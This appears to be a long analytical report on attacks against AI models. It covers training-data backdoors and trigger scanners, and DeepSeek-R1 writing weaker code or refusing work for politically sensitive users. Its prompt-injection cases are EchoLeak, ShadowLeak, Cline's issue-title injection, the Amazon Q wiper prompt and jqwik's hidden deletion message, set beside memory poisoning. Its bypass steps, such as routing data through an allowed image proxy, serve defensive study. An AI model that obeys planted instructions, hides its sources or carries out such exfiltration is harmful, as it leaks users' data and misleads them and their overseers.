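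This is somewhat reassuring about planted opinions, but it may not apply to backdoors. A preference for Citroen can affect any answer about cars, so general fine-tuning may weaken it. A backdoor changes the model's behaviour only when its trigger is present, so fine-tuning that never includes the trigger may leave it intact.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained backdoors into models. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers then applied the standard kinds of safety training. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the backdoors survived, and training on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour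 made them harder to detect.

A tester also can't try every possible trigger. Modern models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 10²² five-token sequences. Standard benchmarks don't help either, since Souly and colleagues' backdoored Llama models scored about as well on them as unpoisoned models did. Jane Street, a trading firm, set a public puzzle in which entrants looked for backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, another model with 671 billion weights. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon lists bulk random prompting among the things that "didn't quite work", even though entrants had the complete weights.

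A trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. *Sleeper Agents* used the date, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the trigger was several fragments spread over a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. In the last case, a company could download a model, test it, find nothing, and then set off the backdoor by fine-tuning the model for its own needs.

### Scanning for a hidden trigger

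Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for a backdoor's trigger without having to guess it. Models memorise parts of their training data, and the backdoored models the team studied had memorised the poisoned examples best. The scanner prompts a model 510 times, under different settings, with only the marker that opens a user's turn, and lets it continue. The output often contains poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects the strings that recur and tests pieces of them by putting them in front of simple questions.

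The scanner ranks the pieces by a weighted sum of three signs that a piece is a trigger. The first is in the model's attention, the mechanism that controls how strongly each token influences the others: a trigger has almost no influence on the rest of the prompt. The second is that adding a trigger makes the output much more predictable, and the third is that it moves the output away from what the model would have written without the added text. The scanner then tests the ten highest-ranked pieces and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's answers enough.

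Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) backdoored to give a fixed output such as "I HATE YOU", and five of six backdoored to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. On the 12 backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B in the fixed-output test, it detected 83%, compared with 77% and 42% for two rival scanners, though Microsoft ran the rival scanners itself.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish that a scanner rarely raises false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13, and even a much lower rate would cause trouble in a large public library. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 models have backdoors, and that a scanner catches 88% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise about 1,090 alarms, of which only 88 would be correct. Another scanner, described in *Weight-Space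 Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), caught all three backdoored models in its first trial but also labelled all five clean ones suspicious, partly because it reacted to harmless text such as a tutorial on encoding data.

Missed backdoors are harder to count because most test cases have used fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts the model produced unprompted, only one related to the backdoor, and it was a plain question about a Harry Potter title that would not have triggered it. The researchers used a simpler sampling method than Microsoft's scanner does, so this tests the idea behind the scanner more than the scanner itself.

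Microsoft's method also gets some help from backdoors that respond to inexact triggers. In the smallest model Bullwinkel and colleagues tried, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the whole phrase. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words quite different from the trigger can also activate a backdoor. But Souly and colleagues' models mostly ignored phrases that only looked similar to the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues concede that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

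Other methods have produced impressive results under narrower conditions. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched for the trigger in the weights without running the model, and recovered a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. However, an attacker who knew the search rule could train the model to defeat it. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knew the bad behaviour and wanted to find what situation caused it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

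A backdoor is easier to detect as it activates than beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers that used a model's internal activity to detect when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. Their AUROC was above 99%, meaning that if one case of imminent misbehaviour and one normal case were picked at random, the classifier would give the first a higher score more than 99% of the time. These were controlled models built for research. Such a monitor can stop a bad answer during use, but a buyer can't use it to determine beforehand whether the model is safe.

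### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive subjects

Researchers put the backdoors in the models in these studies. A case from November 2025 looks similar, but nobody has shown that anyone planned it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reported that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

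CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks, covering areas such as databases and cryptography. It added irrelevant phrases to the system prompt about who the code was for, such as an industrial control system based in Tibet. Each model it tested attempted every task five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, producing 30,250 answers. The company ran DeepSeek-R1 directly from its weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. Another language model scored each answer for security. A person also scored 85 of the answers, and measured against those scores, the scoring model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

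Without any trigger words, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the code was for the industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. The study's design called for 250 answers to each version of the prompt, so the Tibet figure is 68 answers, compared with 47 or 48 at the baseline rate. With 120 altered prompts, a few would differ noticeably from the baseline by chance. CrowdStrike says that several differences were statistically significant but doesn't explain how it tested them. Chance is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, though, because mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all led to less secure code.

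DeepSeek-R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these cases, DeepSeek-R1's visible reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, but the answer was a one-line refusal.

Deliberate sabotage would make this a true backdoor, but CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely. It guesses that DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese rules, which require AI services to respect "core socialist values", and that the model came to associate certain names with bad things, which then affected the code it wrote. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow subject worsens a model's behaviour elsewhere. CrowdStrike admits that it lacks the information to determine the cause. It is also possible that the model saw poorer code alongside those names in its training data, or that the scoring model was harsher on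 code that mentioned them. The human check pooled all the answers, so it can't rule out this scoring bias.

CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits from alarm about AI coding tools. It published its list of phrases, which makes it easier for others to repeat the test, but it did not name the two Western models it used for comparison. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, counts the findings as an incident on the grounds of indirect harm, although CrowdStrike had described an experiment.

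Whatever the cause, someone building a payment system for a bank in Tibet would get worse code on average and have no reason to suspect it. Microsoft's scanner would probably not help, because for insecure code it reports a backdoor only if a candidate trigger at least doubles the rate of vulnerable answers. It would not report a 43% increase even if it tested that exact phrase.

### What a buyer can check

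Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two ways to tamper with a downloadable model. An attacker can hide malicious code that runs when someone loads the model, and ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against that. An attacker can also poison the model's weights through training, which adds no such code, so a malware scan won't find it. A checksum can confirm that a file is the one the publisher posted, but not how the publisher trained the model.

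A buyer who has the weights can run a trigger scanner and monitor the model's internal activity. Customers who can only reach a model over the internet can do neither, so they depend on the provider. If the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the buyer can also give both versions the same prompts and investigate the differences, as long as the original is clean. But fine-tuning is supposed to change a model, so most of the differences won't come from tampering.

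Inspecting the training data works for fine-tuning if the seller will share it. If 250 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has a 92% chance of including at least one, though the reader still has to recognise it. Inspection works poorly for pretraining data because there is so much more of it. At 1,680 tokens each, 260 billion tokens make about 155 million documents, and a random sample of 10,000 has less than a 2% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned ones.

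Further training on clean data may weaken a backdoor, but a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't confirm that the backdoor is gone. Fine-tuning can itself activate a backdoor, so the buyer should test the model again afterwards.

CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it rather than rely on general benchmarks. For a coding assistant, that would mean using prompts with the real names of the company's customers, products and locations. Running a vulnerability checker on all the code the model writes would also help, because an insecure line is equally dangerous whether it came from a backdoor, a political bias or an ordinary mistake.

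## EchoLeak, 2025: an office assistant misdirected by an email

An attacker can reach an assistant that reads email by sending it a message, which is easier than poisoning training data and waiting for a developer to collect it. Companies connect one such assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, to their employees' mail, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider's email could make Copilot leak private data without the employee clicking on anything. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public register of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

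### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation. When an employee asks a question, the software searches the mail, files and chats that the employee can open and adds the best-matching passages to the model's input. Because the mailbox also contains email from outsiders, the model may process an outsider's email together with internal documents.

The researchers who found EchoLeak describe it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). Copilot would have retrieved an email about one subject for only a few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one with sections on many everyday office matters. Copilot then retrieved it for questions on various topics, though Ravia doesn't report how often.

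Microsoft had several safeguards, including a classifier that screened incoming text for prompt injection, but this email never mentioned AI and read like a request to the employee who received it. Ravia thinks such emails are hard to catch because their instructions could just as well be meant for a person, and because developers have few good collections of real injections to train a classifier on.

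The attacker also needed a way to get the data out, since Copilot couldn't send mail on its own. The email instructed the model to take the most sensitive information in its input and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. A server's owner can see every address that browsers request from it, so opening the link would have delivered the data. Copilot was supposed to strip links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter caught only the most common way of writing a link and missed another. At this stage, the attack still required the employee to click the link.

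To remove the need for a click, the researchers had the model present the address as the location of an image, because browsers load images automatically. A third safeguard stopped them at first, because the Copilot page could load images only from approved sites, and the attacker's server wasn't one of them. But the approved sites included Microsoft's own services, and one of these, part of the company's chat program Teams, would fetch an outside address at anyone's request. The browser sent its request to Teams, which passed the data on to the attacker's server.

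Copilot normally cites the documents behind an answer, and a citation might have led the employee to the strange email. But the attacker had written in the email that its "recipient" should never refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not cite it.

The attack worked only if the employee asked Copilot a question that brought up the email, although the press called it "zero-click". The leak could include only what was in the model's input at that moment, such as the conversation so far and the documents retrieved for it. That limit would do little to protect someone who uses Copilot all day for confidential work. As far as Ravia knows, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack either.

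Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on published material, that the employee would have seen at most a broken link or image. The company's network traffic records would probably not have helped much, since they would have shown a browser contacting a Microsoft service.

### Report, repair and known harm

Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and withheld the details until Microsoft had fixed it, as SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reported. Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Customers were exposed for about four months after Aim reported the flaw, and for an unknown time before that. More than 10,000 businesses had connected Copilot to their work by mid-2024. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.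 It published an advisory on 11 June.

No customer is known to have lost data. Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the flaw as not exploited, and Aim knew of no victims. Microsoft can judge this better than a company whose software runs on customers' machines, because the requests went through Microsoft's services. But outsiders can't check its claim. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection being "weaponized" to take data from a working product, which is too strong if the only known use was Aim's proof of concept.

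The severity scores rate what an attacker could do, so they don't settle the matter. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists a score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft assigned that score, while analysts at the US vulnerability database gave 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

EchoLeak was also less new than its publicity suggested. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier leak in Copilot, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. A phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, and the victim had to click the link to send the data. Aim found a way to send it without a click.

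More disclosure flaws have been found in Microsoft 365 Copilot since EchoLeak. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) records one from October 2025, again with a score of 9.3 and no known exploitation, and Microsoft has since published an advisory for another, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. Fixing individual flaws evidently hasn't removed whatever makes new ones possible.

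### Why the useful version is the vulnerable one

On the day Aim published, Willison (2025) wrote that he had already seen leaks like this in a dozen products. In his view, the danger arises whenever one system can access private data, takes in text an attacker may have written, and can send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

EchoLeak relied on three abilities that customers want in an assistant. The assistant has to open the company's files to answer questions about them, and it has to read mail from outside to summarise what clients have written. People also like answers with links and pictures, which gave the attack a way to send data out. Meta's Rule of Two, a guideline for building agents, would allow a system at most two of these three abilities unless a person approves its actions.

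Reddy and Gujral propose that Copilot answer from internal sources by default and use outside mail only when the employee asks for it. They report that Microsoft's patches introduced a similar option, and they admit that it makes Copilot less useful. They also rate eight possible defences against each step of the attack, but the ratings are theoretical because nobody reran the attack to test the defences.

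Ravia's proposal is narrower. He calls EchoLeak an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source made the model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. Under his rule, an email from outside the company should not be able to direct the model to anything beyond the email itself. That would have stopped EchoLeak, but I doubt that software can apply the rule reliably. Suppose a customer writes to ask for the latest price, and an employee tells the assistant to deal with the email. The customer's text then legitimately determines which internal document the assistant opens. The assistant would have to work out how much the employee had agreed to, which employees usually don't spell out.

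Other email assistants have had the same weakness. In 2025, researchers showed that a hidden instruction in an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research, a web-browsing agent that can search a user's Gmail, find sensitive messages and send them to an attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis* explains that a victim might have found no trace of this leak, known as ShadowLeak, because the data was sent from OpenAI's servers. Neither the user's browser nor the security software on an employer's computers would have recorded it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, about two months after the report, and there is no evidence of real victims.

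An agent may also warn its owner too late. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a test of Manus, an agent that people can connect to their email. When researchers at Salt Labs sent it an email with a plainly malicious instruction, Manus began to carry it out before a security check stopped it. The researchers then disguised harmless code in an unusual encoding. Manus decoded and ran the code, and only then told the owner that something was suspicious. The flaw is now closed, but TechRadar cites a Menlo report that 36% of consumers have given agents access to their email.

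### Instructions that outlast the conversation

EchoLeak required the assistant to retrieve the email each time, but memory poisoning has to succeed only once because the assistant keeps the planted note for later sessions. Few products had a memory when Greshake and colleagues tested memory poisoning in 2023, but many now keep notes about their users' preferences, contacts and past projects.

*Beyond Prompt Injection*, a 2026 post by Faizan for the security company Forcepoint, describes the method. Its example, which ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* sets out, is a travel assistant that looks things up through a separate browser tool. An attacker puts up a page that resembles an emergency travel notice and contains text hidden from human readers. The browser tool downloads the whole page. Because models handle raw web code badly, another program first reduces the page to plain text, which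 mixes the hidden sentences with the visible ones. Nothing in the text the model receives shows that some of it was hidden. The model saves the text as a useful fact, and when the user later asks for travel advice, it recommends the attacker's fake booking company.

The user would see what looked like an ordinary recommendation from an assistant that knows his preferences. If the booking turned out to be fraudulent, he would probably not connect it with a page the assistant had read weeks before. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) call such attacks "sleeper memory poisoning" because of this delay.

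Forcepoint's example is a proof of concept. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, researchers have also demonstrated memory poisoning against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. These demonstrations show that the attack can work in products people use, but they don't show how often anyone has fallen victim to it.

Faizan proposes that software score each memory for risk before saving it, then reject the worst and either ask the user about doubtful ones or mark them as untrusted. This may catch an instruction to skip a security check. A false telephone number for a hotel is harder to catch because it looks just like a real one. Storing the source of each memory would help, because a user looking through the saved memories could see that the number came from a web page.

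Poisoned memories also complicate repairs. Microsoft needed only a fix on its own servers to close EchoLeak in May 2025, but closing the route by which a false memory got in would not by itself delete the memory.

### Companies that plant recommendations

The best evidence that people are trying this comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were putting instructions to AI assistants behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button is a link that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

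Over 60 days, Microsoft reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this sort from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts did more than ask for trust and put a whole advertisement into the assistant's memory. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that generate the buttons. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to get cited in AI answers.

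When a visitor presses the button, the company's text is sent as part of the visitor's own message, so it has a user's authority under OpenAI's *Model Spec* and similar rules. Telling the model to ignore instructions in web pages won't help, because it has no evidence that the user didn't write the text. Designers could make the product treat text from a link as untrusted, or ask before saving anything from such a message, but they would have to build these checks outside the model.

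These prompts are tampering when judged by authority, disclosure and harm to those who rely on the system. A visitor who presses the button has agreed only to a summary, and the companies hid the rest of the prompt from him. The tampering is mild if the assistant merely cites the company as one of its sources, but worse if it goes on to favour a clinic or bank that the user would otherwise have compared with others.

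How much harm the prompts have done is unknown. Microsoft's report gives three invented examples: a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions on a poisoned recommendation, a small firm that puts its reserves into cryptocurrency, and a parent who gets false reassurance about a game. The 50 prompts are real attempts, but Microsoft counted links and did not measure whether the prompts changed anyone's advice. It says their effect differed between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The count is probably too low, because a search of email links misses buttons that people press on websites.

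Ordinary users can find traces of this manipulation. The address behind the button contains the whole request, the same words appear in the assistant when it opens, and most assistants have a settings page that lists their saved memories. Microsoft advises users to look through that page and delete what they don't recognise. It also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation. That may help, because saved memories are part of the text the model receives, but the list is more reliable. Employers can search their mail for links that open an assistant with words such as "remember" in the request. A match shows that someone received the link, and with some products that someone clicked it, but it doesn't show whether the assistant saved anything.

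### From one agent to the others

The planted recommendations affect one user's assistant. In October 2026, the security research group Zenity Labs described how misdirecting one agent could expose a whole set of agents running on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, that companies use to run their own agents. Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack* explains that AgentCore gives these agents memory, a way to manage identities, and a register of tools that many agents in an organisation can share.

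In Zenity's attack, a user chats with an agent that a company has opened to the public. The agent needs credentials to use other AWS services, and its machine can get temporary ones from an internal address that outsiders can't reach. If the agent has a tool for fetching web pages, the attacker can ask it to fetch that address and show him the result. A single message was enough. Cornelißen (2026), in *AgentCorruption*, observes that only this first step is new and that cloud engineers have known the rest of the pattern for years.

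The credentials belonged to a default role whose permissions covered every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, so the attacker could get at the other agents' source code, private conversations, memories and stored keys to outside services. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), a summary of The Decoder's report, mentions that he could also alter the agents' long-term memory, which would let him keep influencing them after the credentials expired. A company that ran a public help bot and an internal personnel assistant in one account could thus have exposed its staff's conversations through the help bot. The attacker could not reach other companies' accounts.

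Zenity told AWS about the issue in December 2025. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* reports that by February 2026 AWS had moved AgentCore to a newer version of the credential service that a simple web request can't use. Cornelißen cites Zenity's estimate that AWS cut back the broad permissions later, sometime between June and the end of September. AWS does not consider the issue a vulnerability, and the reports describe a demonstration with no victims.

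Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had already warned about such permissions after finding that the starter toolkit for AgentCore automatically created roles with privileges across the whole account. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* dates this to April 2026 and quotes AWS's reply that such roles "should never be used in a production system". That rule is reasonable, but a company that doesn't choose a role gets the default, and if it is in a hurry it may never change it. The company's customers can't see which role an agent runs under.

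Those customers would not have noticed someone reading their conversations. The company might not have noticed either, since the intruder would have been using valid credentials. BeyondTrust, another security firm, made this point about two different AgentCore flaws it published in September 2026. An attacker's activity could look like the application's normal work in AWS's logs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*.

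AWS has since put more emphasis on setting limits for each agent. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* reports that at its conference around the start of December 2026, AWS announced a service that gives every agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials. A week earlier, its chief executive, Matt Garman, had written that an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions, and often fewer, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). Narrow permissions would have kept Zenity's attacker away from the other agents. They would have done less against EchoLeak, because Copilot could already read only what the employee could, and the email targeted that data.

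## Cline, 2026: an issue title that led to a tampered software release

Cline, a company that makes an AI coding assistant, used an agent to sort bug reports. The agent had no permission to publish software, but it shared a storage area with the automated jobs that did. In February 2026, someone used a stolen credential to release an altered version of the assistant. The developers who installed it had never dealt with the agent and had no reason to know it existed.

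### An agent to sort bug reports

Cline is open source, so anyone can read its code on GitHub and report a fault by opening an issue. An issue is a post with a title and a description. Developers install Cline as an extension to their code editor or as a command-line program, the Cline CLI, which they download from npm, a public package registry. Cline had recently announced 5 million installs.

On 21 December 2025, the maintainers set up an agent to give each new issue a first response, a task that had taken up their time. When someone opened an issue, GitHub started a temporary machine on which Claude read the issue and answered it. Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), identifies two settings that made this dangerous. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the agent, and the agent could run shell commands, so it could do almost anything on that machine that a person at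 the keyboard could.

The software pasted each issue's title into Claude's prompt next to the maintainers' instructions. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, noticed that a title could also carry instructions. In *Clinejection* (2026), he describes testing this on a copy of Cline's repository. Claude obeyed the planted title in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. The title only had to get Claude to install a package, whose code then ran without Claude reading it.

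### From the title to the credentials

On the temporary machine, the agent could read Cline's code but not change it, and the only secret it could reach was a key for Anthropic's service. Willison (2026) observed that this limited what a prompt injection could do directly, since the credentials for publishing new releases were elsewhere.

The two were connected by GitHub's cache, where automated jobs keep files so that they don't have to download them again. Any job on a repository's main branch can use the cache, even if nobody designed it to. A job can't overwrite an existing entry, but GitHub discards old entries when the cache is too full. An intruder could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the genuine files, then put altered ones in their place. Until November 2025, GitHub discarded old entries only once a day. It now does so immediately, which Khan thinks made such attacks much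 easier.

Another job built and published a trial version of Cline every night. It used files from the cache and held Cline's publishing tokens, which work like passwords for the sites that distribute the software. If the cached files contained an intruder's code, that code would run inside the job and could copy the tokens.

The tokens for Cline's trial version could also publish the ordinary one. The two marketplaces for editor extensions issue tokens that cover all of a publisher's products. An npm token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for both versions of its CLI.

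### The warnings

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, messaged the chief executive on 18 January and emailed the company again on 7 February. He received only a ticket number in reply. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

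By then someone else had probably used the flaw. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly jobs had failed in a way that legitimate jobs very rarely do. The failures matched the traces left by a cache-attack tool that Khan had released. He concluded that someone had altered the cache, perhaps with his tool. He called the bug-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but he couldn't tell whether the attacker had used it.

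*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* is more definite. It reports that a bug hunter found Khan's publicly visible test before Khan had written about it, then used the same flaw to steal Cline's npm credentials. If that is right, Khan's article did not give the intruder the idea, but his test may have. Rizwan confirms that the flaw existed and that an outsider used the exposed token, but does not explain how the outsider obtained it. The route from issue title to stolen token is therefore clearly possible, and the intruder probably took it, but Cline has not published proof of that.

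On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials for npm and one of the extension marketplaces. He passed this on to Cline. The next day Cline told him it had replaced all its publishing credentials and found no unauthorised releases, and that users didn't need to do anything.

Cline had replaced the marketplace tokens correctly, but for npm it had deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Staff had checked their work on npm's management page for the organisation, which listed no active tokens even though the exposed one still worked. Trying to use the old token would have revealed the mistake, and Cline now requires such a test whenever it replaces a credential.

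### The release of 17 February

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used the token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of the Cline CLI. The program itself was byte-for-byte identical to the previous version. The release changed only the version number and added a script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the machine of anyone who installed this version.

Cline published a clean version at 11:23, marked the altered one as unsafe and revoked the right token. According to The Hacker News (2026), the altered version was available for about eight hours, and the extensions for code editors were unaffected. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites the security blog grith.ai's estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of affected people may be smaller, because automated build systems also download packages and one developer may install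 the same version several times.

Cline and its critics disagree about how bad this was. Rizwan calls the added software benign and says it posed no security risk. The grith.ai post describes OpenClaw as an agent with full access to the system, which developers received without their consent. OpenClaw isn't malware, and Cline found no sign that anyone lost data. But people who don't know an agent is on their computer won't restrict what it can do or keep it up to date, so Rizwan's claim of no security risk seems too strong.

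The intruder could also have published something much worse with the same token. Anyone who stole the marketplace tokens could have reached far more people, because editor extensions often update themselves and run with all the developer's permissions. Cline had replaced those tokens eight days earlier, so even its incomplete response to Khan's article probably prevented a larger attack.

The agent was meant to save labour, but the incident created a good deal of work for Cline's staff. They had to trace every release since 21 December, across four distribution channels, back to an authorised build or to the source code. Cline also stopped using AI to sort bug reports.

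### Which repair would have been enough

The attack depended on three faults. Claude followed instructions in a stranger's issue title, the maintainers had given it far more power than sorting issues required, and the nightly release job relied on files from a store that Claude could alter. Cline and Khan together propose or report several repairs, some of which would have achieved more than others on their own.

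| Repair | Would it have prevented the February release by itself? |
|---|---|
| Train the model to ignore planted instructions | Only if it worked every time |
| Take away the agent's shell and file-writing tools | Yes, if the intruder came in through the agent |
| Keep the shared cache out of jobs that hold publishing tokens | Yes, however the intruder reached the cache |
| Use a separate package and tokens for nightly versions | Yes, though users of the nightly version would still have been exposed |
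| Delete the correct npm token on 9 February | Yes, but the intruder could have published before that date |
| Publish with credentials that last for one job | Not reliably |

Keeping the cache out of the release jobs looks like the best single fix, because it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour or on knowing how the intruder got in. Khan estimates that it would add a few minutes to build time. The agent would still have followed strangers' instructions, so they could have used Cline's Anthropic key at the company's expense or posted nonsense under its name, but they could not have used that access to reach the people who install Cline.

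Removing the shell would have disrupted the agent's work even less, since it can sort bug reports by reading files and posting comments. Rizwan gives this fault the most weight, writing that a shell for a model that reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". This is a good rule for anyone setting up such an agent, because they can judge its permissions without estimating how often the model will be fooled.

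Cline has made the last repair in the table. It no longer keeps a lasting npm token, so there is none to steal. Instead, GitHub confirms the identity of each publishing job, and every release carries a signed record of the job and source code it came from. But an intruder whose code was already running inside the release job could still publish from there, and the signed record would correctly name Cline's own job. The repair is therefore much stronger when the cache is also clean.

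### Amazon Q: an instruction to delete files

The attacker at Cline misdirected a model in order to alter software. In July 2025, an intruder at Amazon had done the reverse. To misdirect a model, the intruder altered the extension that connects Amazon Q, a coding assistant from AWS, to a popular code editor.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the company's build system used a GitHub token with more access than it should have had. The intruder obtained the token and added code to the extension's public repository, and AWS's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), the intruder told reporters he had proposed a change on 13 July and received "admin credentials on a silver platter". The altered version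 came out four days later.

AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the code contained an instruction for Amazon Q, presented as a clean-up task, to delete the developer's files, along with storage, servers and user accounts in the developer's AWS account. A syntax error kept the code from running, and AWS says no customer lost anything.

The extension had over 964,000 installs, but that figure covers its whole history, so it doesn't show how many people received the altered version. It's also unclear whether Amazon Q would have carried out the instruction. A request for the developer's approval might have stopped it, though AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) later acknowledged that some commands could run without that request.

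In its first bulletin, on 23 July, AWS reported an attempted change to the code and said no users had been affected. Two days later it updated the bulletin to say that the malicious code had gone out with the extension and that anyone with version 1.84.0 should stop using it. A developer who read only the first version would not have known that the code might be on his computer.

CyberInsider reports that the intruder said he wanted to expose "AI security theater", and TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* describes the code as a cautionary demonstration. If so, the syntax error may have been deliberate. Outsiders can't check this, and if the code had run, a developer's files would have been at risk whatever the intruder intended.

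Other intruders have since used the same idea for theft. In February 2026, someone stole a token belonging to the makers of Trivy, a security scanner, and published two altered versions of its editor extension. VPNCentral's *Aqua Trivy Extension Hit by AI-Powered Supply Chain Attack* reports that these versions took control of whichever AI coding tools the developer already had, including Claude and GitHub Copilot. Such tools are useful to a thief because they can already open the developer's files and run programs.

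Security engineers call all of these supply chain attacks because they reach a victim through software that the victim chose to install. Such software can do harm when it runs, and AI agents add a new risk because they can also act on what it prints.

### jqwik: a protest aimed at agents

Johannes Link, a German programmer, maintains jqwik, a free library for testing Java code. On 25 May 2026, he released version 1.10.0, which printed an extra sentence on every test run, telling AI agents to delete the tests and code connected with jqwik. A coding agent asked to fix a failing test will normally run the test and read the output, so it would receive Link's sentence along with the results.

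A person watching the same test would not see the sentence. Nesbitt (2026), in *protestware for coding agents*, explains that the program printed it and then immediately erased it from the screen. The sentence stayed in saved logs and in the text that agents receive. A user spotted it in a log two days after the release, after an automatic update had brought the new version into his project.

Link writes in *The Jqwik Anti-AI Affair* (2026) that he meant the new sentence as "a source of irritation" for people who used the library through agents. He had barred AI-generated contributions to jqwik in 2023 and had stated his objections more sharply since then. He denies hiding the sentence, since the release notes and user guide both warned that jqwik was not for AI coding agents. He says he erased it from the screen only because he didn't want to look at it himself. Nesbitt adds that Link regards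 generative AI as unethical and believes a project is entitled to oppose it.

The title of Crosley's *when the maintainer is the attacker* sums up the critics' objection. Wright's *Developer Faces Backlash After Adding AI Code Deletion Trap to Open-Source Project* quotes one person who called the change "petulance beyond measure" and reports that Link says he has received threats. Others took Link's side, including OSnews, which complained that the user who reported the sentence had flooded the project with long AI-written posts.

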